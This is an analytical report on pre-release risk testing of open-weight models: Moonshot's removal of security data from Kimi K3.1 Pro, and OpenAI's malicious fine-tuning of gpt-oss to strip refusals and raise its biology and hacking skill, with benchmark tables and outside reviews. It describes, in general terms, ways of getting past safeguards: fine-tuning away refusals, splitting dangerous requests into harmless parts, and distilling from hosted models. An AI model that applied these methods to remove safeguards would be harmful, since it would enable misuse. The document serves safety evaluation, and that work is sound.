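According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general text for mid-training, a stage between the initial training and the final tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it did not want its open weights to push AI hacking ability beyond what already existed,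 according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

Unlike OpenAI, Moonshot published results with and without the removal. In its in-house test, a model gets three attempts at each task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which adds the figure for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI.

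| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal worked, but its effect was small. The unfiltered version scored 57 points higher than the previous model, and the released version kept about five-sixths of that gain. Maier points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. However, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test might have shown a wider gap, because the unfiltered version already solved nine tasks in ten.

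There are probably two reasons why filtering did less here than in the biology experiment. First, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing it, so a model that gets better at coding will get better at hacking even without security exercises. Virology is easier to separate from the rest of what a model needs to know. Second, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. K3 already had some ability. In the government evaluation published by NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models.

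The scores describe the model before anyone outside Moonshot has changed it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights have been public since 4 November, under a licence that permits fine-tuning and redistribution. Security exercises are much easier to find than dangerous biology material, and the unfiltered version shows that they improve this model, so a capable group could probably recover a good part of the missing 9.5 points. IT之家 estimates that the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, which is too much for a home computer but not for rented servers.

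Moonshot defends the release mainly by arguing that closed models with stronger hacking skills had already been available for three months or more. Published scores do put K3.1 Pro behind its closed rivals. On ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits, it scored 74.7, against 83 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But those rivals are hosted models, protected by filters, monitoring and account bans. An attacker may get more out of a weaker model that nobody monitors than out of a stronger one whose filters keep blocking requests.

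A comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant and better supports what Moonshot did. On the in-house test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the released version scores below it. Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Removing hacking skills makes the model less useful to them too, since the same data teaches a model to find flaws for attack or defense.

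Ding and Anderson report that other Chinese developers dealt with the problem in different ways that year. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Once an organisation fixes such a flaw, the fix keeps working however people later alter the model. Alibaba launched its new flagship Qwen model in November without publishing the weights, so it could still use every protection available for a hosted model.

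## How OpenAI simulated an attacker

OpenAI could not count on the safeguards inside gpt-oss to withstand a capable attacker, so it tried to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Its researchers acted as the attacker, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to be as skilled as possible at biology or hacking, and then tested the result.

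### Why refusal tests fall short

Developers of open-weight models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by sending a model unsafe requests and reporting how often it refused. Gpt-oss looked safe by this measure. OpenAI reports in the model card that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category of its standard test, which covers subjects such as hate, self-harm and violent crime. When testers added known jailbreaks, the model still avoided unsafe answers about 98% of the time.

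These results are useful to a company that plans to run the model unchanged, but much less so for deciding whether to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues point out that the results describe only the released version, and a determined attacker may train a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes the many users who lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards from the few who are highly motivated.

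A test score can also understate a model's knowledge if the model refuses to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had argued that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify a model, including fine-tuning. It quotes this position in the gpt-oss model card. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately.

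The idea has since gained some support among Chinese developers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the model developer Z.AI.

### The assumed attacker

The outcome of such a test depends heavily on the attacker's assumed skills and resources. Wallace and colleagues assume a technically skilled attacker who knows machine learning well and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker can collect training material on a dangerous subject and has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

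That upper limit makes sense, since anyone who could build an equivalent model would have much less use for OpenAI's. But the budget alone does not mark the limit very clearly. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. So the main things this attacker lacks are the know-how, the data and the money for the failed experiments that come before a successful training run.

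It may seem odd to simulate such a well-equipped attacker when OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice. The two fit together because altered models spread. Tse and colleagues describe four tiers of attacker:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build software around it
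- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to a developer's

They consider the interaction between these tiers more important than any single tier, because ordinary users can download models that the stronger groups have altered. The attacker OpenAI imagined probably falls between the professional teams and the well-resourced actors.

Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for general science or security work could make it more dangerous even if the person training it intends no harm.

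OpenAI described this attacker more precisely than it had described any attacker in its Preparedness Framework. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Apart from its definition of a novice, OpenAI's policy uses broad labels such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Several companies did not describe an attacker. Many of the 12 developers promise realistic tests, but Zhang objects that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker. For instance, whether a researcher should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on the attacker's money and patience.

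Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues define the skill, infrastructure and money of OpenAI's attacker fairly well, but they give no team size or time limit. Time matters a good deal because the weights stay public indefinitely.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

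OpenAI's simulated attack had two parts. One was training meant to remove the model's refusals. Afterward, gpt-oss refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the training had damaged the model's reasoning, OpenAI would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

The other part was meant to raise the model's skill in a single dangerous field as far as possible. OpenAI trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, using the same internal training system it uses for its reasoning models, and tested both at the highest reasoning setting. Wallace and colleagues were looking for gains in these two fields. They did not expect a dramatic rise in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been through a large amount of reinforcement learning.

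OpenAI also tested a version with its refusals removed but no extra skill training, to distinguish abilities the model already had from those the training added. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from letting the model browse the web. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, so removing refusals could not raise its scores on them.

OpenAI attacked only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. It did not release the weights of the altered versions, and it described the training only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even a general description could help an attacker a little, but they judge that the benefits of openness outweigh the risk.

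### What OpenAI compared the model with

OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would be dangerous in absolute terms and whether it would be more dangerous than what people could already get, and each question needed a different comparison.

OpenAI assessed absolute danger mainly by comparing the altered gpt-oss with its hosted model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below High capability, so if the altered gpt-oss did no better, it was probably below High too. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks, or by splitting a dangerous request into parts that look harmless. In the cybersecurity tests, the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so OpenAI used it unchanged. OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with human experts where it had their scores.

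The argument from o3 depends on the judgement about o3 being correct, and that judgement was a fairly close call in biology. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, so a model that roughly matches it has little margin for error.

To estimate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune those three models, so the comparison may overstate the danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted search product that seemed to be built on DeepSeek R1, to gauge how much browsing or further training could improve an open-weight model.

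The fine-tuning paper and the model card report slightly different figures. Wallace and colleagues tested the near-final checkpoint, while the model card's figures come from the released version, so the scores are not exactly comparable. In the paper, for example, the altered gpt-oss scores one point higher than o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge, while in the model card o3 is still the best model on that test. A one-point gap means little by itself, but the claim that gpt-oss scored below o3 on every biology test holds only for the model card.

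### The outside review

OpenAI sought outside reviews of its method from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who had co-written research on AI agents that exploit software flaws. It sent them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR also received transcripts of the o4-mini tests. The reviewers could then question OpenAI's researchers for an hour.

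None of them repeated the attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that large worst-case experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so the company thought outsiders would be more useful checking its methods and evidence. That is a fair argument about the most expensive attacks, but it left outsiders relying on OpenAI's account of how well the training had gone. SecureBio's own biology tests of the altered model were a partial exception.

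OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

A recommendation had to be feasible within 14 business days, bear on catastrophic risk, and concern either extra tests or better elicitation (getting the most out of a model's abilities). An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review was not an endorsement of the release.

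The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six urgent. It reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six, so the three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected must have come from SecureBio or Kang. The table covers these nine, with METR's six first.

| Urgent recommendation | Outcome | What OpenAI did, or its reason for declining |
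|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Adopted | Corrected a version that overstated scores and tested all the models again |
| Fine-tune on biology material closer to ProtocolQA | Adopted | Added practice material on faulty procedures |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing time or attempts | Adopted | Published the curves |
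| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and access to data | Adopted | Defined the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Adopted | Reported results with only the refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for High capability | Partly adopted | Explained that it makes an overall judgement, but kept its thresholds private |
| Use best-of-N, which picks the best of several attempts, in all tests | Rejected | Had tried it in some tests and expected little more from the rest |
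| Leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds | Rejected | The test measured something that no other test covered |
| Measure how far an open model could fill in where hosted models refuse | Rejected | Hosted models rarely refuse the mostly harmless test questions |

ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR reasoned that this test might decide whether a model counted as High, so an error in it could change that classification. OpenAI also checked that gpt-oss never refused the questions, and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online so that a model could not have seen them in training.

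The reviewer who wanted to drop ProtocolQA thought it poorly matched the troubleshooting that real laboratory work requires. OpenAI accepted that the test was imperfect but said that removing it would leave a major gap, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping the test was the more cautious choice if a high score could push a model into the High category. But ProtocolQA was also the main biology test that models were still failing, so a low score on it was an important part of the evidence that a model was safe to release.

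The last recommendation in the table points to a real gap. An attacker could use a stronger hosted model for most of a project and turn to gpt-oss only for the steps that the hosted model refuses, so gpt-oss could add to the danger even though it is weaker than o3. OpenAI replied that its hosted models already answered nearly all the test questions, because most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the calculation would reveal little. This is right about the tests OpenAI had, but it leaves open how useful gpt-oss would be to someone combining models this way.

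METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about thresholds. OpenAI's model card lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers that recommendation only partly addressed. This probably explains why OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as implemented, while METR counts eight. When METR raised the issue again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning pass marks set in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

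Setting a pass mark before testing stops a company from moving it after seeing the score, but outsiders can confirm this only if they know the mark. METR suggested that OpenAI could at least show its thresholds to outside reviewers before running the tests. The model card gives some markers, such as the score of an 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI has not explained how many of them a model must pass, or in what combination, to count as High.

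The fine-tuning paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. In the first version, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR abstract, they wrote instead that the findings led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

### What could break the estimate

An experiment of this kind shows that an attacker could reach at least a certain level of skill, but not that nobody could go further. Zhang cites a similar warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but not to be safe. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests do, but this is true only if the tester is at least as good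 at tampering as the attackers will be.

At least in the summer of 2025, OpenAI had good reason to think it was better equipped than most plausible attackers. It had the training system behind its own reasoning models, specialist datasets that a novice could not easily have assembled, and researchers who knew which settings worked best. Even so, OpenAI warned in the model card that its hacking results were probably lower bounds.

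OpenAI's estimate does not cover groups with more resources than its assumed attacker. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider such groups, and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have better data than OpenAI and not realize that it was making a weapon easier to build. It would only need to be able to improve gpt-oss a lot, not create a similar model from scratch. Leaving out such companies seems more serious than leaving out hostile states, which have other ways to get dangerous expertise.

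**More computing.** OpenAI left estimating the cost of such an attack for later work, so it is hard to tell how much of a seven-figure budget its own training runs represent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, which costs about $20 at $2 to $3 an hour, to improve an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score. They argue that tests should allow for the different ways an attacker could improve an agent with a fixed amount of computing.

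Wallace and colleagues found much less room for improvement in hacking. They attributed this to gpt-oss having already been trained extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks. Most of the failures they saw were general, such as poor use of time. They also tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning in the cybersecurity tests, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. So OpenAI was probably close to the limit of the methods it tried.

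Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data could have strengthened their attack. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking exercises, for example, covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also did not put back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training text, although the team thought this might add more than reinforcement learning could. An attacker with a good private collection of material could plausibly beat OpenAI's result, especially in biology, where much depends on knowing specific facts.

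OpenAI gave the altered models little more than a web browser or a command line. Other researchers had already got better results from software that keeps track of a long task and divides it among several copies of a model. Wallace and colleagues list the lack of such software among their limitations. OpenAI's experiments with choosing the best of several next steps brought only small gains. This is some evidence that tools were not the main obstacle, but the technique is much simpler than the software other researchers used. METR was largely satisfied with this part of the work. By its count, OpenAI carried out all four of its urgent recommendations on elicitation and five of seven overall.

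Casper and colleagues object more broadly that fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. People can also cut out parts of a network, edit its weights directly or merge it with another model, and a safeguard that resists one kind of tampering may fail against another. This objection matters less for gpt-oss because OpenAI had already brought refusals close to zero, so another way of removing them would add almost nothing. But a better way of adding skill could make OpenAI's estimate too low.

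New attack methods have appeared since OpenAI's tests. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers made open-weight models better at harmful tasks by training them on apparently harmless answers from a stronger hosted model. OpenAI had tried something related in its hacking tests, training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. But that precursor was only somewhat stronger than gpt-oss. People who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 still have it and could train it on answers from the far stronger hosted models of late 2026.

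Skilled attackers may also need fewer people than OpenAI's scenario suggests. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., September 2026) reported that an independent team of seven had trained open-weight models to a leading level of hacking ability. Presumably the team started with newer and better models than gpt-oss, so this does not show that OpenAI misjudged its own model.

A developer can allow for this uncertainty by leaving a margin. Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower danger threshold for measured capability in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because people run open-weight models in more varied and less controlled settings and more kinds of attacker can modify them. OpenAI applied the same definition of High to gpt-oss as to its hosted models. It may still have left a comfortable margin below that level, but it has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can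 check the margin's size.

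## What the biology tests found

Biology was the area where gpt-oss came closest to High capability. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in biology if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat. OpenAI tested the model alone on written questions and compared its answers with those of other models and of scientists, rather than directly measuring how much the model helped novices. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on many of the questions but fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

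### The tests and their scoring

OpenAI ran four main tests itself, two of which it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work. One of those two, Tacit Knowledge, is a multiple-choice test of know-how that people in a field rarely write down. To answer some of its questions, a person would need to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors. For others, they would need to have tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI and Gryphon never published the questions, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

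The other is Gryphon Free Response, which requires long written answers about creating a biological threat. An AI model grades each answer against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI checked this grader's judgements against a biosecurity expert's. This test is the only one of the four that gpt-oss often refused to answer.

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can debug laboratory procedures. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI adapted 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a well-known published procedure with a serious error in it, along with the disappointing result, and asks the model how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options, which made the test harder and more like real laboratory work. TroubleshootingBench uses 52 unpublished procedures with subtler errors, which often concern physical technique.

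SecureBio ran four more tests on gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues describe them in an appendix. In three of the tests, a question can have several correct options, so guessing produces much lower scores than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

| SecureBio test | What it measures | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens chosen by experts | several correct options |
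| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | knowledge of basic methods in molecular biology | 200 questions, several correct options |
| Virology Capabilities Test | solving problems in virology experiments | 101 text-only questions, several correct options |
| World-class Biology | rare knowledge and inference in specialised areas of biology | 70 open questions, graded with rubrics |

Some models could search the web during the tests. OpenAI blocked sites likely to contain the answers, and on ProtocolQA it also used a classifier to look for cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

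OpenAI used different kinds of expert score for different tests, so comparisons between the human scores need some care. On Tacit Knowledge, the "consensus" score of 80% uses the experts' most common answer to each question. An expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than four-fifths of the others, scored 63%. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used only the 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Just 12 people took that test, so the figure depends heavily on the scores of two or three of them. On ProtocolQA, 19 scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42%. The higher comparison score was 54%, which OpenAI calls a consensus score in the model card and Wallace and colleagues call the 80th percentile.

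### Scores before and after malicious fine-tuning

The table shows the percentages Wallace and colleagues obtained with the near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. The version of o3 without refusals could browse the web, but the Chinese models could not.

| Model or group | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
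| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| the same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| the same, with extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 63 to 80 | about 20 | 42 to 54 | 36.4 |

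The original gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. Training it to stop refusing, without further training in biology, raised its score to 62.5%, so the knowledge was already in the model.

The middle rows show what each step of the attack added. Browsing added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge and between 0.9 and 4.4 on the other tests. The extra biology training, the most demanding part of the attack, added about two points on average: 0.3 on Tacit Knowledge, 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. An attacker who could only remove the refusals and connect a web browser would therefore have achieved most of what OpenAI's own specialists did. This matters for the threat model because far more people can do those two things than can run reinforcement learning on a seven-figure budget.

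Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at debugging, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. Even so, the final model scored only 1.7 points higher on ProtocolQA than the original had. It solved the equivalent of about 30 of the 108 problems, compared with 42 for o3 and 58 at the higher expert mark. On TroubleshootingBench it solved about 13 of 52, compared with 17 for o3 and 19 for the 80th-percentile expert.

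The fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 scored about the same on the two Gryphon tests, although on Tacit Knowledge gpt-oss is a point ahead in the paper's text and slightly behind in its table. On the debugging tests, o3 was clearly stronger.

Gryphon Free Response hardly distinguishes between the models. Once OpenAI had got around the refusals, every model scored more than three times the approximate expert score, and the two highest scores belonged to open-weight models without browsing. Wallace and colleagues treat the differences between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the three Chinese models on this test as noise. Language models write long, thorough answers, which probably earns them rubric marks that a busy expert would miss, so the scores don't show that these models understand biological threats three times as well as specialists do.

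OpenAI calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling its results, and some intervals were several points wide, partly because the test sets were small. On TroubleshootingBench, one question is worth almost two points, so gpt-oss's 7.3-point lead over DeepSeek R1-0528 comes to about four questions. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless found that both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss were significantly better than the Chinese models on this test. The model scored similarly to its rivals on the other tests, and no open-weight model in the table came close to experts at debugging.

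### SecureBio's results

The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average across SecureBio's four tests. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI cautioned that the software used to give R1-0528 a browser made this comparison somewhat uncertain.

Test format may explain why o3 was ahead in OpenAI's results but not in these. Its lead came almost entirely from ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where a model has to work out the problem and explain it without any options to choose from. Three of SecureBio's four tests provide options. The fine-tuned gpt-oss may be better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, and producing one would be more useful to a novice with a failed experiment. World-class Biology is the only SecureBio test without options, and an average over all four could hide a gap on it.

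Besides the four tests, SecureBio gave the model longer design exercises and tasks for AI agents, and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI wrote in the model card that, across this wider set of work, the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". That fits the debugging results better than the four-test average does. OpenAI published no scores for the additional exercises, so readers cannot check its summary.

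The virology results look more worrying. In the model card, OpenAI used an older SecureBio set of 350 troubleshooting questions, on which human experts averaged 40%. Every model it tested scored higher, and o3 did best. Experts averaged 22% on the newer Virology Capabilities Test, but that figure comes from the original test, which includes laboratory images. SecureBio gave gpt-oss only questions that didn't need images, because the model can't process them.

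Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers the virology test substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. One reason is that the virology questions target practical knowledge relevant to working with animal pathogens. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI's most reassuring biology result came from one of the less informative tests. Two facts weaken this objection. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA was harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice original that Epoch AI was judging, and TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, gave a similar result.

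Beating the average virologist can't be enough to make a model High. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI did not classify GPT-4o as High. If OpenAI had used that test alone, with the median virologist's score as the threshold, GPT-4o would have qualified before OpenAI built gpt-oss.

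OpenAI based its conclusion mainly on the debugging tests. It wrote that gpt-oss did not yet meet the company's indicative thresholds for High on complex debugging, and that a text-only model has limited use in laboratory work that depends on sight. The second point is fairly weak for an open-weight model, because users can pair it with one that describes images. The first is stronger, because gpt-oss missed the expert marks on both debugging tests even after OpenAI had trained it for the task. But METR noted that o3 also fell below both marks, so they separate experts from models much more clearly than they separate gpt-oss from o3.

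### ChatGPT agent and the High designation

During the delay, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, use a computer terminal and connect to a user's other services. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High in biology. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and did the same for GPT-5 that summer.

ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, but OpenAI classified only ChatGPT agent as High. It had not given o3 that classification when it released the model in April. The judgement about ChatGPT agent must have depended partly on factors other than the scores, such as what a model might achieve with better tools or how sure OpenAI was of its tests.

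There are still good reasons to rank gpt-oss below ChatGPT agent. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was clearly weaker than o3 at debugging, and SecureBio found it less reliable on longer tasks. ChatGPT agent was generally at least as skilled as o3 and could work through many steps with several tools, whereas gpt-oss had little more than a browser.

However, OpenAI published no direct comparison between the two, and used o3 as its point of comparison. By the time it published the paper in August, it was treating a system that scored similarly to o3 as High. A result slightly below o3's was therefore less reassuring than it would have been in April, and a result level with o3's, as on SecureBio's tests, was even less reassuring.

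Precaution also had very different consequences for the two products. When OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High, it could turn on further safeguards and launch the same day. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence, along with the monitoring and rapid response that accompanied the launch. ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product whose safety case depended on such safeguards rather than on the model being too weak to do serious harm.

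gpt-oss had no safeguard likely to survive fine-tuning, so the same precaution would in practice have meant keeping its weights private. OpenAI has never said that this influenced its decision, and the Safety Advisory Group's finding was about the model's capability. Still, outsiders have reason to want the thresholds in writing, because OpenAI had more to lose by taking the precaution with this model. If anything, doubtful evidence called for more caution with the open-weight model, because OpenAI could not correct a mistake after releasing it.

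### From written answers to laboratory work

Even if a model scores well on these stand-in tests, a novice who could become dangerous with its help would still have to ask useful questions, notice when an answer is wrong and do the work by hand. Researchers have since run trials that cover some of these steps.

In 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI models and tests them, described one of the larger trials. Working entirely on computers, novices attempted ten tasks from eight sets of biology problems, including virology troubleshooting and the analysis of human pathogens. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

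The novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert results available. This is good evidence that novices can make use of a model's skill on written problems, and it bears on gpt-oss because o3 was one of the models in the trial. But the novices did worse than the models alone, so they must have lost some of the benefit by asking poor questions or failing to recognise good answers.

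Laboratory trials have found much smaller effects. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on work in viral genetics, either with AI models or with the internet alone. They estimated that AI help made people 1.42 times as successful, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a quarter less success to more than two and a half times as much. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, and the people who had them moved through the work somewhat faster.

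*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a much smaller trial, in which ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The group with AI did slightly better, but ten people are far too few to show whether the AI was responsible. In both laboratory trials, wrong answers from the models sometimes delayed the participants, who also lacked the practical skill to use good answers well.

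Together, the trials suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps an untrained person at a laboratory bench. Dividing 4.16 by 1.42 would not show by how much, because the two multipliers come from different people doing different tasks. The finding supports OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, at least for novices working alone. Hong and colleagues tested models from the same summer as gpt-oss, which trailed o3 at debugging and would probably not have helped the participants more.

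The trials' implications for the High threshold are less clear, partly because OpenAI has not published how large an improvement would count as "meaningful". If the true effect were near the top of the interval that Hong and colleagues found, many people would consider it meaningful for a task with such serious consequences. The Framework also refers to novices with basic technical training, who may be better at the hands-on work than the people in these trials.

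People with more training appear to gain a good deal from AI models, at least when writing plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 doctoral-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI models averaged 0.64, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the graders judged no plan fully workable. There seem to be no comparable trials of experts in a laboratory, but Cai writes that SecureBio has checked AI-written procedures in real laboratories and they worked. The weak practical results in the novice trials may therefore be due more to the novices than to the models' instructions, and a person with laboratory experience could get more out of the same model.

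OpenAI did not report a trial of this kind for gpt-oss, with either novices or experts. A trial with the fine-tuned version would have tested whether the model met the High definition much more directly than any of the eight tests did. But it would have been slow and expensive, and OpenAI would have had to give volunteers a model it had deliberately made as dangerous as it could.

Scores on written tests have kept rising since then, but unevenly. In April 2026, SecureBio measured a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3, on the full Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any expert who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for a later model. But on ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, also from 2026, scored 43.8%, ten points below the higher expert mark. The laboratory trials predate these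 gains, so they are better evidence about what people could do with gpt-oss in 2025 than about what someone could do today with gpt-oss and a newer hosted model together.

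## What the cybersecurity and self-improvement tests found

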